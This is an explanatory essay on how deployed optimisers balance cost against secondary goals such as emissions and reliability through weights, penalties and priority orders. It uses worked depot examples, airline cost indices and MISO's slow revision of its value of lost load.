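# How deployed optimisers trade off secondary objectives that their operators rarely inspect

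## How an optimiser combines several goals

An optimiser is software that searches possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated formula. Companies and public bodies use optimisers to route delivery vans, decide which power stations generate and fill staff rotas. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the software day to day, usually not the vendor or engineer who designed it. Most optimisers have one main goal, very often low cost, and some secondary objectives, such as low emissions, fairness or safety. These goals conflict. For example, the cheapest rota may make the same people work every weekend. A few numbers and rules in the software determine how much of one goal the system gives up for another, and an operator can run it for years without looking at them.

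Google sells a route-planning service. Its formula, given in Google's *Cost model*, adds up the costs per vehicle, per hour and per kilometre, plus a penalty for each shipment that the plan leaves out. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs a dispatch engine that sets the output of power stations across the national market. The engine looks for the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of lines and generators, and AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) sets the penalty for breaking each limit. The software company Timefold offers a program that assigns employees to shifts. Timefold's *Constraints* explains that the program scores each candidate rota on keeping to legal and physical rules, on filling the shifts, and on softer matters such as cost and fairness.

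Someone must decide how to balance an optimiser's goals, and the timing of that decision matters. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) distinguishes methods that take a person's preferences before the search, after it (when the person can see the available trade-offs) or in rounds while it runs. Designers tend to fix the balance beforehand when a system produces new plans all day, because consulting a person each time is impractical. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes this as common practice and gives a deployed example from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, whose software matches orders to couriers using weights or priorities that the company configures for each market. People who work with such a system usually see the chosen plan but not the alternatives.

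### Four plans for one depot

Suppose a depot's optimiser has four workable plans for delivering a day's parcels. The figures are invented. The last column uses a formula, introduced later, that prices CO2 at 80 euros per tonne.

| Plan | Cost (euros) | CO2 (tonnes) | Score at 80 euros per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5.0 | 10,400 |
| B | 10,060 | 4.2 | 10,396 |
| C | 10,200 | 3.8 | 10,504 |
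| D | 10,150 | 4.1 | 10,478 |

Every step to a cleaner plan costs money, so none of the four is simply worse than another. Each is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available plan improves on it in one goal without being worse in another. Emmerich and Deutz give the formal version for goals that the optimiser minimises. Write fᵢ(x) for the result of plan x on goal i. Then plan x dominates plan y if

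fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every goal i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one goal j,

and a plan is Pareto-efficient if no feasible plan dominates it.

This is a weak requirement, because it rules out wasteful plans but does not determine which efficient plan to run. Deployed software does not always meet it. When Ceyhan ran the courier software on a past situation with 449 orders and 284 couriers, two settings gave the same total delivery delay (285 minutes) and travel time to pickups (668 minutes), but one plan had 10 minutes of pickup delay and the other had 4. The extra 6 minutes brought no improvement on the other two measures. Ceyhan notes that the company's algorithm does not guarantee the best score, and many solvers stop on purpose once they are within a set distance of it, called the solver tolerance.

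### A weight is an exchange rate

The simplest way to choose among efficient plans is the weighted sum. Each goal gets a weight, a number that multiplies it, and the optimiser minimises the total:

minimise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x).

Suppose the optimiser scores each of the depot's plans as cost + w × CO2, where w is the weight on CO2 in euros per tonne. At w = 80, plan B has the best score, four euros better than plan A's.

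The weight is the most the system will spend to avoid one more tonne. Going from A to B costs 60 euros and saves 0.8 tonnes, or 75 euros per tonne. Going from B to C costs 140 euros and saves 0.4 tonnes, or 350 euros per tonne. Any weight below 75 therefore gives A, any weight between 75 and 350 gives B, and anything higher gives C. Raising the weight from 80 to 340 would more than quadruple the stated importance of the climate without changing the plan. Lowering it from 80 to 74 would switch the plan to A and add 0.8 tonnes a day.

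Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain this unevenness geometrically. On a graph of one goal against the other, the weight corresponds roughly to the slope of the curve of efficient plans, so evenly spaced weights can produce plans bunched on one part of the curve. In the depot example, eleven weights from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 100 produce A once, B three times and C seven times.

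Exchange rates also arise between goals that nobody meant to trade off. Google illustrates its route planner with a dog daycare that runs one truck. The driver costs 27 dollars an hour, air conditioning on the road adds 2.50 dollars an hour, and fuel costs 0.08 dollars per kilometre. An hour of driving therefore costs as much as 369 kilometres of distance. Each figure is a sensible estimate of a real expense, but an operator who hoped that the distance term would also hold down emissions would find that it has almost no influence compared with time.

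Units matter just as much. Energy Exemplar's *Multi-Objective Modelling*, part of the documentation for the power-system model PLEXOS, describes a case in which the software minimises total system cost plus 0.1 times total CO2 emissions. Emissions fell significantly and cost rose, as expected. If cost is in dollars, the 0.1 amounts to a carbon price of 100 dollars per tonne when emissions are measured in kilograms, but only ten cents per tonne when they are measured in tonnes. Gurobi, which makes a widely used solver, advises customers to put goals into the same unit where they can, especially when they use weights.

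### Plans that no weight selects

Plan D cannot win at any weight. It costs 90 euros more than B and emits 0.1 tonnes less, so it beats B only if a tonne is valued at more than 900 euros. It costs 50 euros less than C and emits 0.3 tonnes more, so it beats C only if a tonne is valued at less than about 167 euros. No weight meets both conditions. D comes closest at a weight of 350, where B and C tie and D's score is 55 euros worse than theirs. Yet D is Pareto-efficient, and a manager who saw all four plans might well pick it.

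A graph of cost against CO2 shows why. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line, with its slope set by the weight, out from the cheap, clean corner until it touches a plan. The straight line joining B and C passes through 10,095 euros at 4.1 tonnes. D costs 10,150 euros at the same emissions, so the sliding line always touches B or C first. In general, weighted sums reach every part of the set of efficient plans only when the curve those plans form is convex, meaning it has no dents of this kind. Das and Dennis give a geometrical argument for this rule, which they described in 1997 as already well known.

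Specialists call a plan like D unsupported. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) states that, in problems with two goals, such a point is not optimal for any choice of weights. Dents appear readily when decisions come in whole units, such as whether a van goes out or stays in the yard. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that most of the efficient solutions to problems with whole-number decisions may be unsupported, though this does not establish how often that happens in working depots.

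The loss of D probably doesn't matter if the depot plans afresh every day and only the yearly totals count. Running B on three days out of four and C on the fourth gives an average of 4.1 tonnes at an average cost of 10,095 euros, which is cheaper than D. The loss does matter when the decision is made only once, or when a limit applies to each day separately, because the depot can't then average across days.

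Software documentation can mislead on this point. Energy Exemplar recommends the weighted sum to users who want to explore the full range of efficient plans, and suggests using many closely spaced weights where the curve has gaps. Closer spacing helps on a convex curve, but it will not find D.

### Limits, penalties and priority orders

A hard constraint is a rule that no accepted plan may break, and it offers a way to reach D. The optimiser minimises the main goal and treats the secondary one as a limit L:

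minimise f₁(x), subject to f₂(x) ≤ L.

With a limit of 4.1 tonnes, only C and D qualify, and D is cheaper. A limit also implies a price per tonne, although no one enters it. Tightening the limit from 4.2 to 4.1 tonnes moves the depot from B to D and costs 90 euros, which is 900 euros per tonne. The optimiser places no value on reductions beyond the limit, so at 4.5 tonnes it picks B and would not spend anything more to go lower. No plan meets a limit of 3.5 tonnes.

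Because an empty answer is useless to a dispatcher at six in the morning, designers often soften the limit. A soft constraint is a rule that a plan may break at the price of a penalty, p, for each unit of excess:

minimise f₁(x) + p × max(0, f₂(x) − L).

If the depot has a soft limit of 4.0 tonnes and a penalty of 80 euros per tonne above it, the optimiser again chooses Plan B, which costs 10,076 euros and exceeds the limit by 0.2 tonnes. It chooses Plan C, which keeps to the limit, only when the penalty exceeds 700 euros per tonne. SAP's *Constraints for Optimization* describes the same effect in the company's transport planner, where vehicle capacity is normally a hard constraint and the requested delivery date can be a soft one. If the penalty for lateness has a low weight, the optimiser deals with other costs first and accepts the late delivery.

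Whether a goal is a hard constraint or a soft one can depend on whether the operator leaves a field blank. In Google's route planner, a shipment is mandatory if the penalty for skipping it is left blank. If the operator enters zero instead, the software always skips the shipment unless some other rule requires it.

AEMO's dispatch engine uses penalties on a grand scale. It calculates the cost of breaking a limit as

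penalty factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation,

where the market price cap is the highest price that the market allows. Nearly all the factors put the penalty above the cap, so that the engine uses every available generator, however expensive, before it breaks a limit. With a penalty below the cap, AEMO explains, the engine would break the limit while generators that had bid a higher price stood idle. The relative sizes of the factors then determine which limit gives way first when two of them clash.

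Setting that ranking takes some care because penalties add up. In the 2024 schedule, an AEMO order for a power station to run for system security has a factor of 755. Two limits that the station's owner can submit, a fixed output and a maximum availability, have factors of 380 and 370. Together they come to 750, just below 755, so the order still prevails. AEMO lists this comparison among its conditions for the order's factor. The factors can change, and AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer version of the schedule, dated 2 December 2025.

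What AEMO approximates with large penalties, other systems write directly as a priority order. The optimiser minimises the first goal and records the best value, v₁. It then minimises the second goal among the plans that achieve v₁, and so on down the list:

minimise f₁(x) to get v₁; then minimise f₂(x), subject to f₁(x) = v₁.

If the depot puts cost first, the optimiser picks A. CO2 can then only break exact ties in cost, so the optimiser rejects B, which would save 0.8 tonnes of CO2 for an extra 60 euros, and would reject it even if the extra cost were one cent. If the depot puts CO2 first, the optimiser picks C, whatever it costs.

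This trade-off can be steep, as in Ceyhan's courier data. In the situation with 449 orders, equal weights on the three goals produced 476 minutes of travel to pickups and 368 minutes of delivery delay. Giving travel time strict priority cut travel by 140 minutes, to 336, but increased delivery delay by 1,261 minutes, to 1,629. Some of that gap may come from the imperfect search, but the formula implies a change in the same direction.

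Working systems mix these methods. Gurobi's solver can optimise one goal first and then a weighted blend of others. Timefold ranks rules as hard, medium or soft, so a rota that breaks no hard rules but has a soft score of minus one million beats one that breaks a single hard rule and has a perfect soft score. Within the soft level, ordinary weights apply. In Timefold's example, an employee with a preferred maximum of 240 minutes is given 300, and the rota loses 60 points at a weight of 1 or 120 at a weight of 2. The choice of method also determines which plans an operator can get. Just Eat Takeaway's courier software accepts weights and priority orders but no limits on the goals, so it cannot produce a plan like D at any setting, except by accident when the search stops before reaching the best score.

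### How a secondary objective loses out

Drift is a change in the trade-off a system makes while its settings stay the same. Silent deprioritisation occurs when a goal is still in the formula but has little or no influence on the chosen plan, and nothing reports this. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in the formula for the goal people care about. Proxy exploitation occurs when the optimiser improves the proxy without improving that goal.

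In all of these cases, the formula included the goal, at least through a proxy. A goal can also be missing altogether. If CO2 were removed from the depot's formula, A would be the only Pareto-efficient plan, because B, C and D cost more and their lower emissions would no longer count. Even a complete list of efficient plans would then leave out every cleaner option. The courier formula that Ceyhan publishes has terms for pickup delay, delivery delay and travel time to pickups, but none for how evenly the couriers share the work, which is one possible measure of fairness. Ceyhan's tool, which lets managers explore trade-offs by typing requests in ordinary language, takes the listed goals as given and, as Ceyhan acknowledges, does not systematically detect missing ones. An operator who suspects that a listed goal has lost its influence can raise its weight and see whether the plan changes,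 but a missing goal has no weight to raise, so someone has to notice the harm from outside the system.

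## How the weights are chosen and who checks them afterwards

Someone has to set a weight for every goal in the formula. Designers and operators may estimate the goal's monetary value, ask the people whose preferences should count, adjust the weight until the plans look right, or keep the vendor's setting. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that such choices are political and belong to stakeholders, not technicians. They write about machine learning in government and present no data on who makes these choices in practice. A stakeholder who wants a say would first need to know where the current weight came from, and the records often don't show this.

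### Four ways to get a number

Economic valuation uses the money value of a goal as its weight. A depot might price CO2 at the level of a carbon tax, and the power market in the US Midwest puts a dollar value on electricity that customers go without. The resulting weight has a unit and a rationale, but it can vary widely with the analyst's assumptions. *Optimisation of Aircraft Cost Indices to Reduce Fuel Use* (Edwards, Dixon-Hardy and Wadud, 2015) uses University of Westminster estimates of what an extra minute in the air costs an airline that flies a Boeing 767. Maintenance and crew together cost 6.60 dollars in the low case, which assumes that careful rostering avoids any extra pay for the minute, 25.20 dollars in the base case, and 58.70 dollars in the high case, which includes a relief captain, seven additional cabin crew and overtime. An airline could defend any of the three, but a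 later reader can't tell from the final figure alone which costs the analyst counted.

Structured questioning gets the weight from people's judgements. In one version, called swing weighting, an analyst asks a manager to compare the value of moving each goal from its worst available level to its best. At the depot in the previous section, the four plans differ by up to 200 euros in cost and 1.2 tonnes in CO2. A manager who finds the CO2 improvement half as valuable as the cost saving values 1.2 tonnes at 100 euros, or 83 euros per tonne, and the optimiser picks Plan B. If the plans had differed by up to 3 tonnes, the same answer would have meant 33 euros per tonne. Nobody can work out the value per tonne from meeting minutes that record only that CO2 matters half as much as cost.

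In trial and error, a planner runs the software and, if the plan looks wrong, changes a weight and runs it again. Engineers often design the rewards for learned controllers the same way. The method takes little effort and uses knowledge that experienced dispatchers can't easily put into words. However, the planner stops at the first weight that gives an acceptable plan. A planner who likes the depot's Plan B could settle on 80 or 340 euros per tonne, since both produce it, but the two weights may give different plans once the options change. The settings file will contain the chosen weight, but probably not the plans the planner rejected or why.

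Vendor defaults require no decision from the operator. They may be sensible, since a vendor sees many customers, but they reflect somebody else's costs and priorities. A default that an operator considered and accepted also looks the same as one that nobody noticed. In Google's route planner, for example, a blank penalty field makes a shipment mandatory, and you can't tell from the blank field whether anyone intended that.

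### One number in the cockpit

Airlines have used all of these methods, or something close to them, to set a number called the cost index. A modern airliner's flight management computer calculates the most economical speed for climb, cruise and descent. Flying faster saves time but burns more fuel. The crew enters the airline's cost index, and the computer uses it to weigh time against fuel.

Airbus' *Getting to grips with the cost index* (1998), a guide for airlines, gives the part of a flight's cost that depends on speed as

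C_F × fuel + C_T × time,

where C_F is the price of a kilogram of fuel and C_T is the cost of one more minute of flight. Dividing the whole expression by C_F does not change which speed is cheapest. It leaves

fuel + CI × time, with CI = C_T / C_F.

The cost index (CI) is the weight on a minute of flight time, measured in kilograms of fuel. If time costs 25 dollars a minute and fuel costs 0.25 dollars a kilogram, the index is 100, and the computer will use up to 100 extra kilograms of fuel to save a minute. An index of zero gives the lowest fuel use, and the maximum gives the fastest permitted flight.

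The same number also determines how much CO2 an airline will emit to save a minute. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel releases about 3.16 kilograms of CO2, so an airline with an index of 100 accepts up to 316 kilograms of CO2 per minute saved. Nobody enters that limit, and the formula has no separate term for emissions. A carbon charge affects the speed only if the airline adds it to the price of fuel.

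Airbus gives tables of what a change in the index does. The one for the A320 family on a flight of 2,000 nautical miles includes these changes from an index of 40 (the CO2 column applies the factor of 3.16):

| New index | Change in time (minutes) | Change in fuel (kg) | Change in CO2 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | −200 | −630 |
| 20 | +4 | −150 | −470 |
| 60 | −3 | +200 | +630 |
| 80 | −5 | +300 | +950 |
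| 100 | −5 | +450 | +1,420 |

The last 150 kilograms, between 80 and 100, save less than a minute, which disappears in the rounding.

The index is hard to set correctly. With the Westminster figures for the Boeing 767 and the 2013 fuel price of $1.10 a kilogram, it could be 6 or 53, depending on how the airline counts its crew. Boeing and Airbus also use different units. Boeing divides dollars per hour by cents per pound (Roberson, 2007, *Fuel Conservation Strategies*), so a Boeing index of 100 corresponds to about 76 on the Airbus scale. Jeppesen, which sells flight-planning software, warns airlines against using one number for both makes in *Your Aircraft Are Not Flying at Maximum Fuel Efficiency*.

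Even Airbus uses inconsistent fuel prices in one of its examples, which compares two ways of flying an A340 for 6,000 nautical miles into a headwind. With a cost index of 150, the aircraft arrives ten minutes earlier and burns 1,000 kilograms more fuel than at a fixed speed. Airbus states a fuel price of 0.25 dollars a kilogram but calculates with 0.167, and so finds that the faster flight saves money. At the stated price, the extra fuel costs 250 dollars, which is what the ten minutes are worth, so the airline would gain nothing and emit about three more tonnes of CO2.

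### How often airlines revise the index

Airbus recommends monthly reviews to any airline that wants to be "really cost-conscious". Recent fuel prices support this advice. US airlines paid an average of 2.31 dollars a gallon in April 2025 and 4.11 dollars a year later (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 2026, *U.S. Airlines' April 2026 Aviation Fuel Cost*). If a minute of flight still cost the same, the correct index fell by 44 percent, for example from 40 to about 22. The price increase between March and April 2026 alone would have lowered it by 23 percent. Airlines that fix the price of some of their fuel in advance may have seen smaller changes.

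Airlines' actual practice is less clear. Airbus lists twelve widely varying practices it had come across by 1998. One airline adjusted the index for fuel prices but ignored the cost of time. Another adapted values from other aircraft models or manufacturers, and others chose the index to meet the timetable or to reproduce a cruise speed they already had in mind. Airbus describes only one as starting from a rigorous calculation of both fuel and time. For some models, it also offered a default index to airlines that did not know their own and were not keen to calculate it. The list does not indicate how common each practice was.

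Later work supports this. *Real-time cost management of aircraft operations*, by Burrows, Brown and colleagues, examined the index from a cost-accounting standpoint in 2001. Edwards and colleagues report that it found signs of basic errors and widespread use of one average index for many routes, and that it named failure to revise the index after large cost changes as a likely problem. Roberson describes a Boeing evaluation of one airline whose 737-700s flew with an index of 45 when the best value was 12. Correcting it would have added three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip and saved 1.8 to 2.0 million dollars a year. Changes across the airline's 737 and MD-80 fleets were worth 4 to 5 million dollars. That airline may not be typical, since Boeing presumably chose the case because the savings were striking.

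A better index usually saves a modest amount of fuel per flight, around 1 percent according to Edwards and colleagues. Jeppesen reports that Virgin Atlantic cut cruise fuel on its Boeing 787s by 1.7 percent with Jeppesen's own tool for adjusting the index. The figure is plausible, though it comes from the vendor. Edwards's doctoral thesis (2015) cites an analysis of 257 US domestic flights on a single day. Many flew faster than the standard long-range cruise speed, and slowing them to it would have saved 1.6 percent of fuel. Their indices weren't necessarily wrong, because the time saved may have been worth the extra fuel.

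There is also some evidence that airlines use less fuel when it becomes more expensive, even after allowing for the miles they fly and the aircraft they own. They may be flying slower, taxiing on one engine or carrying less reserve fuel.

None of this evidence measures how often airlines review the index. Edwards calls the academic literature on its use limited, and Edwards and colleagues complain that earlier studies reported miscalculation but not its size. The claim that operators seldom revisit their weights is plausible for airlines, but it rests mainly on manufacturers' experience and a few academic papers, most of them more than ten years old. For delivery fleets and staff rotas, the claim is closer to an informed guess.

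### Why operators might not look

Responsibility for the cost index is split. The manufacturer supplies the formula, the finance department knows the costs, flight operations chooses the number and the crew types it in. Airbus reports that flight operations departments found it hard to persuade their own financial analysts to work out the cost of an extra minute, probably because decision-makers hardly knew what the index was. Eleven years later, *Dynamic cost indexing* (Cook, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) still found that many airlines faced significant barriers to quantifying the cost of time. Using an outside vendor splits responsibility further, because the vendor knows what the weight does but not what the operator values, and the operator may never have seen the formula.

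The usual performance figures are little help in spotting a wrong weight. Near the best setting, a mistake in a weight can change the results on individual goals a good deal but barely changes the total that the optimiser minimises, because the operator nearly recovers on one goal what it loses on the other. Airbus calls the flat stretches of the cost curve around the best setting "least risk areas".

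If the airline whose correct index fell from 40 to about 22 kept the old value, it would lose about 80 dollars on a 2,000-mile A320 flight compared with using an index of 20. The flight would burn 150 kilograms more fuel and save four minutes. Jet fuel weighs about three kilograms a gallon, so at the 2026 price it costs 1.35 dollars a kilogram, and the extra fuel costs about 200 dollars. At about 30 dollars a minute, the time saved is worth only about 120. The flight would also emit nearly half a tonne more CO2. An 80-dollar loss is easy to miss in a fuel bill of many thousands, so a manager who watches only total cost has little reason to investigate.

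Larger errors do show up in cost. Airbus estimated that misjudging the value of time by 5 dollars a minute, which shifted the index by 20 at 1998 fuel prices, could add between 0.2 and almost 2 percent to the cost of a trip. But managers can see the effect on a secondary objective only if someone reports it. *Market performance update* (Bautista Alderete, 2026), a March 2026 presentation to the boards that oversee California's power market, covered prices, wholesale costs, batteries and congestion payments but gave no figure for emissions. California's grid operator does publish emissions data elsewhere, so board members could look them up.

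People also tend to watch reliable machines too little, which psychologists call automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers carry out two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews later research and concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not prevent it.

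In a more recent test, which involved advice instead of monitoring, Dratsch and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified about 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

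These experiments are only indirect evidence about weights. In each one, people had a definite error to catch, on a task they knew they were supposed to check. An optimiser with an outdated weight still produces a workable plan every morning, and checking the weight may be nobody's job. Neglect is therefore probably more likely than in the laboratory, but the experiments did not test this.

### When operators do step in

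Operators sometimes adjust an optimiser's inputs by hand. The California grid operator's real-time market software schedules enough generation to meet a figure for electricity demand. Staff can raise or lower that figure, which is called load conformance. Bautista Alderete reports that they did so 28 percent of the time in January 2025. The average adjustment during the evening peak was 1,260 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A year later, staff adjusted the figure 1.3 percent of the time, and the evening average had fallen to 52 megawatts.

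The 2025 figure is good evidence that control room staff will often overrule an optimiser when they see a reason to, but poor evidence that they examine its weights. Load conformance changes the demand the software must meet and leaves the penalties and prices in the formula unchanged. If staff raise the demand figure to be safe, they get more reserve without anyone deciding what reserve is worth. The later fall doesn't show growing complacency, because it came during a pilot programme meant to minimise the adjustments. Comparing two Januaries also doesn't show whether the grid was run better or worse as a result.

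Shop managers override software too. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and shop at five supermarkets whose software recommended what to reorder. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The researchers' analysis suggests that the managers improved on the software, which ignored the cost of handling goods in the shop.

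Other overrides do harm, at least by the software's own measure. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants' overrides at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, although they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Profit is a fair test of a merchant's commercial judgement, but it would be a misleading test of a dispatcher who overrides a route to spare a tired driver, because the benefit would not appear in the score.

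Overrides can therefore be a useful sign that a formula lacks something, as they were in the supermarkets. But a manager who moves an order from Saturday to Tuesday corrects only that order. The software will recommend Saturday again the following week unless someone collects the overrides and looks for what they have in common.

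## How a fixed weight changes its effect as prices change

A weight in euros per tonne is a price, so it counts for less when other prices rise. With a weight of 80 euros per tonne, the depot's optimiser chooses Plan B, which costs 60 euros more than Plan A and emits 0.8 tonnes less. If wages, fuel and van hire all rise by 10 percent, Plan A costs 11,000 euros and Plan B costs 11,066. Each tonne saved then costs 82.50 euros instead of 75, which is more than the weight. The optimiser switches to Plan A, whose score is now two euros better, and emissions rise from 4.2 to 5.0 tonnes a day although nobody has changed a setting.

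For any two plans, let r be the extra cost of the cleaner one per tonne it saves, and let w be the weight. If all costs grow by a factor k, r grows by the same factor, and the cheaper plan wins once

k × r > w, or k > w / r.

For A and B, w / r is 80 / 75, so the optimiser switches from B to A once costs rise by 6.7 percent. At 2 percent annual inflation, that happens in the fourth year. A weight of 340 also selects B today, but costs would have to more than quadruple before the optimiser switched to A. By stopping at the first weight that produced B, the planner therefore also determined, without knowing it, how long the optimiser would keep selecting B.

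Emissions stay level for three years and then jump by 19 percent, so the jump can't be predicted from the earlier figures. If the optimiser had thousands of plans to choose from, emissions would probably rise in many small steps instead.

Some price rises favour the cleaner plan, B. If all the depot's emissions come from diesel, which releases about 2.7 kilograms of CO2 per litre, B burns about 300 litres less than A. A rise of ten cents per litre would therefore halve B's extra cost and make a switch to A less likely. A hard limit of 4.2 tonnes avoids the problem because the optimiser would keep to it whatever the prices, but it puts no cap on the cost of doing so.

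### Changed surroundings and small adjustments

The facts behind a formula can also go out of date. Suppose the weight on emissions is 80 euros per tonne of CO2, and the depot could move some routes from diesel to electric vans for an extra 12 euros a day. The diesel vans emit 0.24 tonnes a day, and the electric ones would use 300 kilowatt-hours. With the emission factor an engineer entered years ago, 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the change saves 0.12 tonnes at 100 euros per tonne, so the optimiser rejects it. If the grid has since become cleaner and the true factor is 0.2, the change would save 0.18 tonnes at 67 euros per tonne. The depot should then accept it, but the optimiser still rejects it because it uses the old factor.

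Sometimes a setting remains correct as conditions change but takes effect more often. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the wholesale power market from Montana to Michigan and south to Louisiana. Its solar capacity grew by 47 percent in the year to fall 2025. Solar output fades in the late afternoon, and the average amount that other sources had to add between 3 and 7 pm rose from 7 to almost 12 gigawatts. Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, a presentation by the market's independent monitor, attributes a doubling of reserve shortages to this growth. Shortages occurred on only seven days that fall, but MISO's rules for pricing them applied more often without anyone editing the rules.

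Staff can also shift a trade-off gradually. If a planner cuts the depot's CO2 weight by 2 percent whenever a route looks too expensive, the optimiser still chooses B after three cuts but switches to A after the fourth, when the weight is 73.80 euros. This isn't strictly drift, because a setting changes, but it is just as easy to miss if nobody adds up the cuts.

Staff in MISO's control room frequently lowered the limits on busy power lines by 3 to 5 percent, and sometimes by 10 to 15 percent or more, to allow for uncertain flows. A lower limit adds a safety margin, but the software must then run more expensive power stations. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2025) puts the cost at 123 million dollars in 2023. The monitor judged some of the reductions excessive and found no procedure that specified how large they should be. The 123 million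 also includes the cost of sensible reductions, and there is no matching figure for the safety they added. MISO has since improved its tools and procedures.

Deliberately changing a penalty can work well. On 16 September 2025, a major power line failed and overloaded two others. MISO's operators raised the top penalty for overloading those two lines to 8,000 dollars per megawatt-hour, started 700 megawatts of generation and gave several power stations manual instructions. Milton credits the operators' speed with preventing power cuts, but adds that better standing penalties would have handled the overloads at much lower cost than the manual instructions.

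### Eighteen years at 3,500 dollars

MISO also provides the best documented case of an ageing weight. Its value of lost load is an estimate of what customers lose when they go without a megawatt-hour of electricity, roughly a month's use for a US household. MISO proposed a value of 3,500 dollars in 2007, for a reserve market that opened in 2009. Hansen (2024), in *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts*, a presentation on behalf of MISO, gives the calculation:

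0.85 × 1,470 + 0.15 × 15,250 = 3,537.

The $1,470 figure is the median for households. The $15,250 figure is the median for small service businesses, the lowest for any type of small business. MISO said at the time that the result represented the customers who value uninterrupted service least, so the number was low by design from the start.

In the market software, the value capped the prices of energy and reserves, and MISO charged it as the price of energy when a supply shortage forced it to cut customers off. The value also capped what large users could ask for reducing their consumption in an emergency, and it set the top of the operating reserve demand curve, which shows how much the market will pay for spare capacity as that capacity runs short. Under the old curve, even a small shortage added 1,100 dollars to the price of energy. If the most expensive power station in use charged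 100 dollars, the price would jump to 1,200. High prices attract imports and encourage large users to cut back, so the curve determines how much the market spends to avoid power cuts.

Staff could still stop the value from having any effect. On 10 March 2025, the software ran out of generation that could respond quickly enough. According to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025), the price should have been 3,500 dollars for 20 minutes, but MISO had entered adjustments, called offsets, that lowered it by roughly 3,000 dollars. Potomac Economics estimates the market impact at 71 million dollars, and MISO agrees that its choice of offsets was not ideal.

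### How MISO arrived at 10,000 dollars

For the new estimate, MISO used statistical results from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had combined earlier studies of outage costs, and adapted them to its own region. Hansen gives these values for 2023, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Customers | 1-hour outage | 2-hour outage | 4-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 4,337 | 2,420 | 1,477 |
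| Small service businesses | 66,354 | 41,227 | 30,328 |
| Large businesses | 29,472 | 20,391 | 18,194 |
| All customers, 2023 mix | 36,889 | 23,545 | 18,342 |
| 2007 mix (85% households, 15% small services) | 13,639 | 8,241 | 5,804 |

MISO kept the 2007 mix for the main value because local utilities often cut off households first. It used the bottom row to derive values of $10,000 for emergencies shorter than four hours, which it calls a low-end estimate, and $5,000 for longer ones.

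The choice of customers affects the value more than the passage of time does. For the reserve curve, MISO proposed multiplying 35,000 dollars, which is close to the one-hour figure for all customers, by the probability of having to cut someone off. It capped the result at 6,000 dollars, which the curve reaches when that probability is about 17 percent. MISO also lowered the curve's two minimum steps from 1,100 and 2,100 dollars to 600 and 1,100, so a small shortage would cost less.

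Inflation explains only part of the increase in the estimate, and its share depends on the length of the outage. US consumer prices rose by about half between 2007 and 2024, so 3,500 dollars in 2007 was equivalent to about 5,300 in 2024. With the 2007 mix, inflation accounts for about 80 percent of the increase to the four-hour figure of 5,804 dollars, but only about 18 percent of the increase to the one-hour figure of 13,639. The rest reflects different evidence or methods, or a real change in what outages cost.

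### A slow revision

MISO and its monitor, Potomac Economics, knew that the number was old. Potomac Economics recommended an update in 2016. In August 2020, *MISO Revisits Scarcity Pricing Rethink* (Cook, 2020) reported that MISO was reviewing its shortage prices again, three years after shelving a similar effort. MISO published studies in 2020 and 2021, began discussions with market participants in 2023 and filed its proposal in 2024. In April 2025, nearly nine years after the recommendation, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a value of 10,000 dollars, to take effect by early fall (RTO Insider, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*).

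Meanwhile, MISO changed other numbers in the same software. In 2019 it added the 2,100-dollar step to the reserve curve in response to a federal order that let power stations' offers set prices of up to 2,000 dollars. The new step presumably kept the software from giving up reserves to avoid using expensive energy. In 2021 MISO moved to drop a 200-dollar step that it considered too low for a shortage, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Raises ORDC's Lowest Level to $1,100/MWh*. Its staff were evidently inspecting the formula, and the 3,500-dollar figure was public, unlike the weights in many private systems. The case is therefore evidence that MISO knew about the figure but was slow to revise it.

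The expense to utilities may explain part of the delay. A utility that had to buy 100 megawatts for 24 hours during power cuts would pay 8.4 million dollars at the old value and 24 million at the new one. Market participants persuaded MISO to limit the new value in long emergencies, according to RTO Insider's *value of lost load (VoLL)*. A "circuit breaker" lowers it to 5,000 dollars per megawatt-hour after four hours of power cuts, and to 2,000 if they continue for days. In the example, this would reduce the first day's bill to 14 million dollars. The estimates partly support the limit, since longer outages cost less per megawatt-hour, but Hansen justifies it mainly as protection against financial risk.

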